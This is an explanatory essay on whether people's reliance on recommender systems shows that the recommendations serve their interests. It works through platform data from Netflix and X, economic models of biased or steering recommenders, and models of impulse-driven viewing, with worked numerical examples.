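# Whether user reliance on recommender systems shows that their recommendations serve users' interests

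## What it means to infer benefit from reliance

A recommender system is software that selects or orders items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond to each one. Streaming services use recommenders to fill their home screens, shops to suggest products, and social networks to decide which posts appear first. People follow these suggestions constantly, and many companies and some economists take that as a sign that the suggestions are good for users. Whether this inference from behaviour to benefit holds depends on assumptions about users, the system and what "good for" means.

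Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, both Netflix employees, reported in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) that the company's recommender influenced what members chose to watch for about 80% of the hours they streamed. The other 20% came from search. Members discovered two of every three hours they streamed on the homepage, a grid of recommended titles. Years of work on personalisation had cut the monthly cancellation rate by several percentage points, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimated, without giving a calculation, that personalisation and recommendations saved the company more than $1 billion a year. Netflix had about 65 million members at the time. According to Quartz, a business news site, it now has 325 million subscribers and has not publicly updated the estimate.

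Netflix's revenue came only from the monthly fee, and members could easily cancel, so Gomez-Uribe and Hunt thought that raising revenue by improving the product was "fairly equivalent" to raising the value that members got from it. Retention was already so high that even a change of 0.1% took a very meaningful improvement, so Netflix also compared algorithms on viewing time, which tends to rise with retention. The inference therefore runs from hours watched to subscriptions kept, to revenue, to value, and Netflix can check every step except the last. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of the same service, accepts that higher retention "should reflect greater consumer welfare" but makes no precise claim about welfare, because different mechanisms behind the same choice can have different implications for it.

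### How a recommender ranks items

Most large recommenders share a design, which Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, describe in outline. Once moderation has removed the items that break the platform's rules, a fast and rough filter picks a few hundred to a few thousand candidates for the user. For each candidate the system predicts the probability of several responses, such as a click, a like, a reply or a long view. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the candidates by the total:

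score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ might be the probability that the user likes the item, and w₁ the weight the company gives a like. Many systems add other kinds of signals, such as a source's credibility, and then reorder the top of the list for variety.

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) that when a user opens the For You timeline, the 2025 version gathers about 1,700 posts and scores them by predicted engagement. In the 2023 version, the score was a weighted sum of predicted actions, with weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). X still used a weighted sum when it released its code again in January 2026, but the weights it published that August lowered the weight of a reply to 5.0. The 2026 model also predicts blocking,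 muting and reporting, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade site, and negative signals like these lower a post's score because they carry negative weights.

In an invented example, changing the weight given to replies reverses the order of two posts. Post A has a 20% chance of a like from a given user, a 3% chance of a retweet and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B, which makes an irritating claim, has chances of 2%, 1% and 3%. With a reply weight of 13.5, A scores 0.265 and B scores 0.425, so B comes first. With a reply weight of 5.0 and the other weights unchanged, A scores 0.18 and B scores 0.17, so A comes first. The user's likely behaviour is the same in both cases, and only the company's weighting of replies has changed.

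Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour, arising in the normal course of use, that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or some other party. Under this definition, the value may not be the user's, and the correlation may be weak. When Netflix rented DVDs by post, its recommender predicted how many stars out of five a member would give a film after watching it, which is closer to an opinion than engagement is. With streaming, Netflix could record what each member played, when, and for how long, and it turned to that data.

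### Three things called reliance

People use "reliance" for three different facts about a user. The loosest is heavy use of a service. Netflix's count of more than 100 million hours streamed a day is an example. By itself, it is no evidence about recommendations, since someone can open the app every night and search for a title she already had in mind.

In a stricter sense, reliance is how much of a person's consumption comes from following recommendations. The 80% figure is an attempt to measure this, but it is probably too high. Netflix counts Continue Watching, the row of half-watched programmes, among its recommendation algorithms, so if a member used that row to resume a series a friend had suggested, the time spent watching would presumably count. A share of hours also can't be used to work out what members would have watched without the recommendations.

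Dependence is reliance that has become hard to give up because of habit, lost skill or a lack of alternatives. A listener who no longer knows how to find new music without an automatic playlist depends on the playlist, whether or not she much enjoys it. A low cancellation rate doesn't distinguish dependence from reliance that users could easily give up. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) similarly point out in *Behaviorism is Not Enough* that behaviour in general may reflect "a lack of meaningful alternatives". The more dependent users are, the less an observer can learn from their reliance about whether they benefit, because a choice is informative only when the chooser could easily have done something else.

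### Three accounts of a user's interests

Suppose a nurse sits down at ten in the evening before an early shift, and a streaming service can put one of three titles at the top of her screen. At that moment, she would most like the next episode of a thriller. Asked on a quiet Sunday, she would say she wants to spend her evenings on a history series that she keeps putting off. A short comedy would leave her in the best mood and let her sleep, though she would rank it last both times.

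If a person's interests consist in getting what she prefers when she chooses, the thriller serves her best. If they consist in getting what she endorses on reflection (her considered preferences), the history series does, and if they consist in her well-being, the comedy does. The user-best recommender, the system that would recommend whatever is best for her given the same information, would therefore pick a different title under each account.

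Writers differ over which account to use. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, treat the preferences of the forward-looking self as the person's actual preferences and impulses as obstacles to them. Stray and colleagues find little consensus on how to define well-being, although researchers measure parts of it, for instance by asking people how far they agree that "The conditions of my life are excellent". A person's choices are direct evidence of her preferences at the moment of choice. To infer her considered preferences or her well-being from those choices, one must also assume that people tend to choose what they would endorse on reflection, or what makes their lives go better.

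### The argument and its five conditions

The inference is based on what economists call revealed preference, the principle that people's choices show what they prefer. By this principle, a user who played a recommended film when they could have closed the app preferred the film to closing the app.

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, longer sessions mean happier users if the users make every decision by reflection. Suppose a user gets an average value v from each item and would get W from spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. She opens the app only when v is at least W, and she consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average, for an expected net gain of (v − W)/(1 − q). If v is 1.5 and W is 1, raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles her average session from 10 items to 20 and her expected gain from 5 to 10. This link between session length and benefit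 can fail when she makes some decisions on impulse.

Outside such a model, the step from "people rely on these recommendations" to "these recommendations serve their interests" needs five conditions.

1. Users' beliefs about the recommendations are accurate. Someone who takes "recommended for you" to mean "best for you" may follow an item that the platform promoted because it earns more from it, at some cost to the user. This practice is called steering. Even without it, users judge a title partly on what the platform shows them. Netflix, for example, selects which image, award or comparison appears with each film.

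2. The preference that users act on is one they endorse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who refills the bowl may be pleasing him, or may be prolonging something he already wishes he could stop.

3. The system did not itself produce that preference. If months of recommendations have given a man a taste for angry political clips, his satisfaction at getting more of them is weak evidence in the system's favour. Not every acquired taste is suspect, of course. A listener who came to love jazz through a playlist may be glad of it. But the case for calling the change an improvement has to rest on something besides the new preference.

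4. Other people's use has not made staying away costly. A student whose classmates arrange everything on one network will join it, even if she would rather that none of them used it. Her joining shows that membership beats being left out. The whole class might still be better off without the network.

5. "Better than the outside option" is all that "serves their interests" means. The outside option is what the user would do or get without following the recommendation. Say that an evening is worth 2 to her on her own, 3 with the actual recommender and 8 with the user-best one. She is right to rely on the actual system, which gains her 1, and she also goes without the further 5 that a better system would have given her.

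If one of the first four conditions fails, the inference loses its support, but the recommendations may still be good, since a user with false beliefs can be lucky. Condition 5 is a decision about what the conclusion asserts, so no fact about users could settle it. Someone can accept the condition when asking only whether people are better off with the recommender than without it, but not when asking whether the recommender acts as a faithful agent.

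Netflix is a fairly favourable case for this inference. Members pay, they can leave, and most films are just as enjoyable if their friends don't subscribe. Yet the fee buys a catalogue as well as recommendations, and a member may put up with poor suggestions for the sake of one series. Nor does the price show how much members value a single title, because watching one more film costs them nothing extra. In Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?*, the economist Guy Aridor calls this limited or absent price variation a general problem in the attention economy. The inference is weaker for a free social network, where condition 4 is also in doubt.

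### Who accepts the inference and who doubts it

The case for trusting a user's choices is that she knows her mood, her plans for the evening and her tastes, while an outside judge knows little of these and may substitute his own tastes. This supports the objection to paternalism, which holds that overriding someone's choice for her own good requires both better knowledge than she has and some right to act on it. Stray and colleagues describe a hard case in which a system infers that a user has an eating disorder, research indicates that dieting videos are bad for people with such disorders, and the user has said that she wants to see them. They leave open whether the platform may, or even must, refuse her. The grounds for interfering are much weaker when the recommendations are for thrillers or shoes.

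Platforms also argue that what people say they want is a poor guide to what works. According to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, customers ask for as much choice as possible and for thorough search tools, but a few compelling choices, simply presented, work better. They describe two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*. People often think the better list is the one that looks more relevant, which includes the original version of the series, but in Netflix's tests it did worse on viewing and retention than a list that favoured popular titles more strongly. Because the tests used those measures, the example cannot show which list served members better.

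Ekstrand and Willemsen, who study recommender systems, object to ignoring what users say when it conflicts with what they do. They accept that behavioural data are plentiful and predict future behaviour very well. But a user whose words and behaviour conflict may misunderstand her own desires, in which case her behaviour is the better guide. Or she may be unhappy with her behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on it reinforce what she wants to change. The researchers take an example from a 2014 conference talk by Neil Hunt, who co-wrote the Netflix paper a year later. Netflix's key metric, whether people watch, cannot distinguish a member who gets value from the service from one who is addicted to it.

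Behavioural economics gives some reason to think that such dissatisfaction is common, since people often give too much weight to the present and regret it later. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a platform designed solely to make its users happy would have this problem if it inferred what they want from what they do. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that a system that optimises for predictable behaviour will tend to favour quick emotional reactions over reflective choices, because quick reactions are more frequent and easier to predict. Her argument is conceptual, so the size of the effect on real platforms would have to be measured.

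### Why a test needs a separate measure of benefit

More data on clicks, hours or renewals will not settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the same data. A person who loves a service and a person who cannot stop using it both spend many hours on it. If an analyst defines benefit as continued use, the claim that use shows benefit becomes true by definition and cannot be tested.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt encounter this problem when they consider how long a member takes to start playing something. A shorter time might result from better suggestions. But fuller information about each title might lead members to skip films they would otherwise have played, so that they search for longer and end up more satisfied. Of this and similar measures, they write that they "are unable to judge which changes are for the better". They use engagement and retention instead, though whether these indicate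 benefit is the question in dispute.

Testing whether reliance shows benefit requires a measure of benefit that could be low even when reliance is high. Theorists stipulate one by specifying in a model what each item is worth to the user. Laboratory experimenters set a task in which they know the better choice. Field researchers have to estimate benefit. They can take a service away from randomly chosen users and compare how they feel with how other users feel, ask people how much money they would accept to go without it, or ask which items they were glad to have seen. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) frames benefit in terms of regret, meaning what the user lost by following the recommendation. Most work on recommenders uses "regret" for what the platform lost by recommending badly, and only a few studies use it for the user's loss.

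Each measure of benefit assumes some account of what a person's interests are. The price someone would accept to give up a feed reflects her preferences, a question about what she was glad to have seen comes closer to her considered preferences, and a mood scale measures part of her well-being. Two sound studies of the same feed can therefore reach opposite conclusions. Every measure also has weaknesses. Stray and colleagues warn that survey answers shift with the wording of the question and with people's wish to look good. Someone with a strong habit may demand a high price to give it up, in which case a valuation in money repeats the error that researchers wanted to correct, which is mistaking reliance for benefit.

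## Theory: why users may rationally follow a biased recommender

Economists who model recommenders usually assume that users have accurate beliefs about the system and stable preferences that they endorse. Even these users will follow a recommender that serves them badly if ignoring it would serve them no better.

### What the recommender knows

The best reason to trust reliance is that recommenders have information that users lack. A viewer can't be sure what a film is worth to her until she has watched it, and she will only ever watch a sliver of a large catalogue. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, simulated this situation. Each of their users picks 20 items, one after another, from a catalogue of 200. The value of item n to user i is

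xᵢₙ = vᵢₙ + βvₙ

where vₙ is a part common to all users, vᵢₙ is the user's own departure from it, and β sets how much the common part counts. The user starts with rough beliefs about these values and always takes the untried item that looks best at that moment. Trying an item reveals its value exactly and also tells her something about similar items. How much it tells her depends on ρ, the correlation between the values of neighbouring items.

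Without recommendations, these users stay too close to what they know. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and a user initially expects every item to be worth 0, but the first one she tries turns out to be worth 0.5. She now expects 0.25 from the items next to it and 0.125 from an item one step further away, so she picks a neighbour. If the first item disappoints her, a strong enough dislike of risk may still lead her to pick a neighbour, because she is less uncertain about its value.

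Aridor and colleagues compared users with no recommendations, users with a recommender, and users with an "oracle" that gave the exact value of every item. The recommender combined the part of each item's value common to all users with the user's own beliefs, then suggested the best remaining item. It raised the average value of what users consumed, compared with no recommendations. The gain shrank as ρ rose, because users could then learn more from their own experience.

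Even an accurate recommendation can leave the user no better off. Someone who has just enjoyed *John Wick* will probably enjoy the sequel, so the system will suggest it, but she might well have thought of it herself. Aridor and colleagues would therefore value a recommendation by how much better off it leaves the user than if she had chosen for herself.

The recommender in this model has no stake in which items users choose. It falls short of the oracle only because it lacks information about each user's individual taste, so it is close to the user-best recommender, which is limited to the same information. The model shows what a recommender's information can be worth to users when the system reports it honestly, but a company that earns more from some items than from others has a reason to misreport it.

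### What following proves

Suppose that a user knows how a recommender generally behaves, though not why it has suggested a particular item today. Let V₀ be the expected value of her outside option, V the expected value of using the actual recommender, and V* the expected value of using the user-best one. Whenever she sees a suggestion, she can follow it or do what she would have done anyway. If she is rational, she follows it only when following is worth at least as much to her, given what the suggestion tells her. Averaging over all the suggestions that she might see gives V ≥ V₀. The user-best recommender sets the upper limit, so

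V₀ ≤ V ≤ V*

Her decision to follow the recommender is consistent with every value of V in this range. It sets a lower bound on her benefit but doesn't show how far she is from the upper bound.

The lower bound holds on average, so a rational user may still regret many of the suggestions she followed. It also depends on her beliefs. If she overrates the recommender, her choice to follow it shows only that she expected to gain.

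*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* applies the same distinction to a recommender for outings. Under the first criterion, the system suggests an outing only if the enjoyment is likely enough to outweigh the cost of getting there. Under the second, the outing's expected shortfall from the best available activity must stay below a set tolerance. A restaurant across town may be worth the drive and still be much worse than one round the corner, so it would meet the first criterion but fail the second.

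### A recommender that works for the seller

The gap between V and V* can be as wide as the whole range. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must report his findings honestly, but he can choose what kind of investigation to run. His best choice incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows how he designed the investigation.

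The same numbers can describe a shop. A product suits a user with probability 0.3, and buying it is worth +1 to her if it suits her and −1 if it doesn't. Without advice, she expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from buying, so she doesn't buy, and V₀ is 0. A user-best recommender that can tell whether the product suits her suggests it only when it does. She then buys 30% of the time, and her average surplus is 0.3.

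Now let the seller run the recommender. It suggests the product whenever it suits her, and also in a share q of the cases where it doesn't. The probability that a suggested product suits her is then

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

and she has no reason to disobey as long as this is at least one half. When q is 3/7 it is exactly one half. She buys on 60% of occasions, half of those purchases are mistakes, and her average surplus is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.

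| Share of unsuitable cases in which the seller suggests the product (q) | Chance that a suggested product suits her | Occasions on which she buys | Her average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 0.3 |
| 1/7 | 75% | 40% | 0.2 |
| 2/7 | 60% | 50% | 0.1 |
| 3/7 | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| 4/7 | 43% | 0% | 0 |

Until the user stops listening, her surplus equals 0.6 minus the share of occasions on which she buys, so any increase in followed recommendations is an equal loss to her. Her rate of compliance does not reveal the seller's bias, because she follows every suggestion in each of the first four rows. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that whatever a sender can achieve with any scheme of messages, he can also achieve with plain recommendations that the receiver always follows.

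When q is 3/7, the user is indifferent between buying and not buying, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the seller wants. This assumption matters little, since a slightly smaller q would give her a positive reason to buy and still leave her with almost no surplus. The result depends more on the seller knowing how sure she must be before she buys. If some users buy only when they are at least 75% sure, and the seller can't tell which ones, it must either lose them or lower q to 1/7, which would leave everyone else with a surplus of 0.2.

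### Why a firm recommends bad matches

The persuasion example leaves out prices. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) includes them in a model of a monopolist selling a new product to two kinds of consumer. Flexible consumers don't mind the product's particular features, and all of them value it equally. Picky consumers value it highly if it is a good match and very little if it is a bad one, and they can't tell in advance which it is. The firm can tell, but it can't charge the two groups different prices. The product costs more to make than it is worth to a badly matched consumer, so selling it to one destroys value.

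A hypothetical example shows why the firm would do it anyway. Of 100 consumers, 70 are flexible and value the product at 90. Of the 30 picky consumers, 15 would value it at 110 and 15 at 30. Each unit costs 75 to make. If the firm charges 90 and recommends the product only to the picky consumers it suits, it sells 85 units and makes a profit of 1,275. The 15 picky consumers who buy it each gain 20, for a total of 300.

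The firm earns more if it also recommends the product to 5 of the 15 picky consumers with a bad match. A picky consumer who receives a recommendation then has a 75% chance of a good match, so the product is worth 0.75 × 110 + 0.25 × 30 = 90 to her on average, and she still buys. Sales rise to 90 units and profit to 1,350. The 5 badly matched buyers lose 60 each, or 300 in total, which cancels the 300 that the well-matched buyers gain. The combined surplus of the firm and its consumers falls from 1,575 to 1,350. Peitz and Sobolev call such recommendations inflated, and note that the badly matched buyers regret their purchases, even though in the model all consumers knew the firm's recommendation policy when they bought.

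Inflation is profitable because a single price of 90 leaves well-matched picky consumers with a gain that the firm can't charge for. Mixing in some bad matches lowers the value of a recommendation to these consumers until they will pay no more than flexible consumers do, and the firm sells more units without cutting the price. If all consumers were picky, the firm would charge 110 and recommend honestly. It would also recommend honestly if it could charge each group its own price. Consumers would gain nothing in either case, so an accurate recommender can also leave its users no better off.

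The firm inflates its recommendations only while picky consumers are a small enough share of the market. In Peitz and Sobolev's model, the firm also has a second sales channel, which is less convenient and has no recommendations. If a consumer would pay 10 to avoid the inconvenience, the threshold in this example is 57%. Above it, the firm recommends honestly at a price of 110 and sends the flexible consumers to the other channel.

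Requiring accurate recommendations would restore the consumers' 300 in the example. But if 54 of the 100 consumers were picky, the firm would respond by raising its price and moving the flexible consumers to the inconvenient channel. That would waste 460, compared with the 405 that inflation wasted, and consumers would get nothing with or without the rule. Peitz and Sobolev find that such a rule can lower total surplus but never consumer surplus. They also show that, for a range of costs, a marketplace that takes a share of an independent seller's profit would inflate its recommendations as the single firm does.

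Platforms have a motive to bias their recommendations. Peitz and Sobolev cite a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon had changed its search ranking in 2018 to boost items that were more profitable for the company. The report does not establish how much shoppers lost as a result.

### When the platform shapes the outside option

In the shop example, the user's outside option stays at 0 whatever the seller does. A real platform can make that option worse, and users will then follow its suggestions more readily. Users can also make it worse themselves, since someone who expects good suggestions may rationally stop exploring on her own.

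*Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) models a platform that decides which of two products a consumer sees first. One is familiar, and she knows its value. The other is new, is worth either 1 or 0 to her, and earns the platform more. Suppose the familiar product is worth 0.6 to her, and the effort of going on to the second product reduces her payoff by 0.2. If the new product comes first, she buys it whenever she thinks it has more than a 40% chance of being worth 1. She might therefore buy a product with an expected value of 0.45 when one worth 0.6 is a few clicks away. Her choice is rational, but only because the platform put the better product second. For some consumers, whom Boleslavsky and colleagues call captives, looking further takes so much effort that they buy whatever comes first.

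Boleslavsky and colleagues find that whether consumers benefit from understanding the algorithm depends on what they believed beforehand. When consumers cannot see how the algorithm works, the platform does best by always putting the profitable product first, so consumers learn nothing from its position about whether it suits them. When they can see how it works, the platform can use position to persuade them. Consumers who already thought the new product moderately likely to suit them benefit, because seeing it first is now evidence of a good match. If they thought it unlikely, the platform does better by making first place a sign of a bad match, so that consumers who can search move on to the other product. Captive consumers, who cannot search, are left with a worse match.

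The benefit of transparency also disappears if the platform can attach a separate recommendation to a product. Consumers then learn about the match from that recommendation, and the platform always puts the profitable product first. Consumers end up no better off than if they could not see the algorithm.

Prices are also part of the outside option. In *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024) report a simulation in which many consumers choose among competing products, such as travel guides to California. Consumers either inspect products one by one, which takes effort, or start from one picked by a recommender trained on sparse ratings. The recommender raised a user's expected utility by up to 6%, but sellers also raised their prices by up to 16% when consumers had access to it. The benefits tended to outweigh the harm, but once the recommender had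 more than a certain amount of data, the higher prices cost consumers more than the better matches were worth.

Once a recommender has raised prices, each consumer is still right to use it, since refusing would not bring the old prices back. She is choosing between following it and searching alone in a market it has already changed, so her choice doesn't show whether consumers would have been better off if nobody had used one. Calvano and colleagues also set the search cost in their simulation so that a chosen share of users would follow the recommendation. The level of reliance is therefore an assumption, and they had to calculate welfare separately.

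Prices also complicate the upper benchmark. In *How to Mismatch Consumers* (2026), a platform that wants to maximise consumer surplus hides a monopolist's product from some people who would have bought it. The monopolist responds by cutting its price, and total consumer surplus rises from 0.125 to about 0.134. A policy of giving each person the best recommendation at current prices may therefore leave consumers as a group worse off. But worse matches don't always help consumers. Calvano and colleagues found that making a platform recommend the same products to everyone lowered prices but worsened matches so much that consumer surplus fell.

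### When competition, learning and reputation limit steering

Competition limits steering by improving the user's outside option. If the user in the shop example could get a surplus of 0.2 from a rival's recommender, the seller would have to offer her at least 0.2 to keep her. It could then suggest the product in only one in seven of the unsuitable cases, and she would buy on 40% of occasions instead of 60%. With enough rivals, her surplus might approach 0.3, the most that any recommender could give her. But competition has this effect only if she can tell which recommender is better.

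*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models that problem by giving each user a software agent that asks several platforms for an item and chooses among their answers. Platforms cannot change an item's value, but they can exaggerate it. If the true value is r, on a scale from 0 to 1, a platform reports r + λ(1 − r), where λ is the degree of exaggeration. If the agents believe these reports, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims the maximum. The agents then choose at random, and users get the average of what the platforms offer. Competition therefore leaves users worse off if their original platform was better than average.

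An agent can protect its user by keeping a record of how far each platform's items fell short of their descriptions, and discounting later claims accordingly. Zheng and colleagues prove that the user then does at least as well as on her original platform if

gain from accurate comparison ≥ nΨ/T + δ/(2ν)

The gain on the left is how much more the agent would get than from her original platform if every report were true. On the right, n is the number of platforms, T is the number of choices she makes, Ψ is the cost of testing one platform's claims, δ is how much a platform's exaggeration varies, and ν is how random her choices are. Constant exaggeration does little lasting harm because she learns to subtract it, but changing exaggeration is harder to correct for.

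Testing takes time, because the agent learns about a platform only when the user consumes something from it. Suppose all 20 platforms claim the maximum, but her original one always gives her 0.5, a new one would give her 1, and the other 18 would give her nothing. Zheng and colleagues derive a bound that implies she would average at most 0.15 over her first ten choices. In a simulated market based on Amazon data, keeping such records helped correct the exaggeration, but users still got less on average than they had on their original platform.

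These records also depend on the user discovering what an item was worth. She can judge a film or a travel guide fairly well after using it, but she may never find out whether a food supplement worked or a news story was accurate. Even with films, she can judge only the ones she has watched. She can learn from experience that the recommender beats her outside option, but she learns little about better films that it never suggested. Laboratory experiments can test whether people notice a biased ranking at all.

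Reputation has a similar limit. When the seller in the shop example chooses q = 3/7, half of the user's purchases disappoint her. If she expected that, her experience gives her no reason to trust the seller less. Kamenica and Gentzkow list reputation among the ways a sender can commit to a rule, and the seller's recommender depends on such a commitment. A seller that profited from every sale and cared nothing for its reputation would suggest the product every time, and a user who understood this would ignore its suggestions. Concern for its reputation stops the seller from raising q above 3/7 but gives it no reason to lower q to 0.

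A platform that wants its customers to stay has a stronger reason to treat them well, but it may still steer them. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026) models a platform that values consumer surplus as well as its current revenue, for instance because satisfied customers return. For the ranking rules in the model, the platform can change the mix of products consumers encounter to raise its own revenue without changing their surplus, however much weight it puts on that surplus. A shop that takes commissions could therefore keep all its customers while earning more from steering them. Netflix charges members the same fee whatever they watch, so it has less direct reason to steer, and its low cancellation rate is somewhat better evidence that its recommendations serve users than the same rate would be for such a shop.

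## Theory: use driven by impulse

The users in the previous section sometimes gained nothing from a recommender, but they always stopped watching when they wanted to. Kleinberg and colleagues model users who keep watching when they would rather stop. The platform in their model has no products to promote and aims only to make its users happy. It measures how long people stay but not how much they benefit, and it treats long sessions as a sign of success.

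### Two selves in one session

In the simple version of the model described earlier, a user makes every decision by reflection. The average value of an item to her is v, the value of spending the same time elsewhere is W, and the chance that she still wants more after each item is q. In the full model, her reflective self shares the decision to stop with an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item she has just watched. With probability p, that item appeals to the impulsive self, and she moves on to the next one before her reflective self can intervene. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, by analogy with crisps that leave a person wanting one more.

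As before, she wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. But once she has had enough, she can leave only when an item fails to appeal to her impulsive self. She therefore watches another p/(1 − p) items on average, which give her nothing and cost her W each. Adding these extra items to the ones she wanted gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

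Her reflective self also decides whether to open the app. She knows how her sessions tend to go, so she stays away if her expected utility would be negative, and in that case both quantities are zero.

With the earlier values (W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9), she still gains 5 from the 10 items she wants, whatever the value of p.

| Moreishness (p) | Items she wanted | Extra items | Session length | Her utility |
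|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | – | – | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

If a platform raises p in small steps, her sessions lengthen at every step until she abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to the heavy user who announces that she is deleting her account. They prove that if a platform can change only p, the value that maximises session length leaves the user with zero utility. The seller in the shop example also left its customer with nothing, but it was seeking profit, while this platform was trying to please its user.

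While she uses the app, she is at least as well off on average as she would be without it, because her reflective self would otherwise stay away. Yet at the longest session length, she would rather have skipped a third of what she watched. Her protection also depends on estimating p accurately. If p is 0.9 and she believes that it is 0.5, she opens the app expecting to gain 4, but she watches 19 items, more than in any session in the table, and ends up 4 worse off.

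### Long sessions with different causes

The platform could also have reached 15 items by improving its content. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.9 to about 0.933, she wants 15 items and gains 7.5 from them. The platform sees the same average in both cases.

Knowing how often each session length occurs would not always help either. The formula for average session length can be rewritten as 1/(1 − q) + 1/(1 − p) − 1, so swapping p and q changes neither the average nor, as it turns out, the probability of any given length. Sessions averaging 11 items might contain, on average, 10 that she wanted and 1 that she didn't, or 2 that she wanted and 9 that she didn't, provided that the 2 were valuable enough to bring her to the app.

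Moreish content isn't always bad for her, since what grips the impulsive self may also please the reflective one. Suppose raising p also raises v by 0.4 times p. Her utility is then 6 at a p of 0.5, compared with 5 for content with no moreishness. It falls to 4.2 at a p of 0.8 and to zero at about 0.9, where she watches almost 19 items. Her utility therefore rises with session length over the first part of this range and falls over the rest.

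Session length can be a misleading measure of utility even when impulse plays no part. A long series of instructional videos may hold a user's interest for longer than a short video that would have answered her question. If v falls from 1.5 to 1.2 while q rises from 0.9 to 0.95, her average session doubles to 20 items but her utility falls from 5 to 4.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, when the content that maximises session length is worse for the user than other available content, it is either more moreish or holds her interest for longer at a lower value per item. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising session length gives her close to the best result available. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. So whether long sessions show benefit depends on the catalogue, and usage data alone don't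 reveal what kind of catalogue it is. Lerman's argument that quick reactions dominate behavioural data is a reason to expect recommenders to drift towards moreish content.

### What else the platform could measure

The number of users is another clue. A second user might have better things to do, with a W of 1.1. She gains 4 from a session when p is 0 but would lose 0.4 when p is 0.8, so she leaves, while the first user stays and watches 14 items instead of 10. Average session length among the remaining users rises even though the platform has become worse for both users, and a company that tracked only its active users would miss the decline.

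The platform could also ask people how long they want to spend and compare the answers with how long they stay. If p is 5/6, the first user would say 10 items and watch 15. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising this gap, because a person who never opens the app has no gap. They prefer to use surveys to find out when engagement is a trustworthy guide, though surveys yield far less data than clicks. If changes that lengthen sessions also tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on session length.

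Design changes provide another test. Some services let users insert reminders to take a break, which the model treats as items with low value and low moreishness that leave the user's appetite for real content intact. Suppose a break replaces one item in ten, is worth nothing in itself and always returns control to the reflective self. With p at 5/6, the user's utility rises from 0 to about 0.9. With p at 0, it falls from 5 to about 3.9, since the breaks only waste her time. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, they were probably staying on impulse. Autoplay should have the opposite effect. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

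### Enrichment and temptation

Impulse can also affect which item a person picks. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two values for each user. Enrichment is what she gets from consuming it, by whatever standard she truly cares about. Temptation is its immediate pull. She chooses the option with the highest score, where

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

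and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that she gives to enrichment when choosing. Her options are the recommended items plus one outside option, which varies from one occasion to the next.

Recommending only the most enriching items fails as a remedy for temptation because users may not watch them. One of the researchers recalls that the first DVD they ordered from Netflix was *Lawrence of Arabia*, which they returned unwatched four months later. They finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

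An invented example with λ at 0.25 shows the problem in numbers.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Outside option: scrolling another app | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Outside option: revising for an exam | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |

If the user would otherwise be scrolling, recommending only the documentary leaves her scrolling, with an enrichment of 1. Recommending only the science show gives her 6. Recommending all three gives her 2, because she picks the cat videos. In the previous section's models, a user could ignore an extra suggestion and be no worse off, but here one can do unlimited harm if it is tempting enough and bad enough for her.

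If she would otherwise be revising, the science show harms her, since it replaces an enrichment of 9 with 6. The platform serves her best by recommending nothing, or by recommending the documentary, which she will ignore. She would therefore use none of the suggestions from a user-best recommender that evening, while one that offered cat videos would have her full attention and leave her 7 worse off than no recommendation would. So the lower bound from the previous section, V ≥ V₀, no longer holds. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self enforces this bound by refusing to open the app, but the user here has no such veto.

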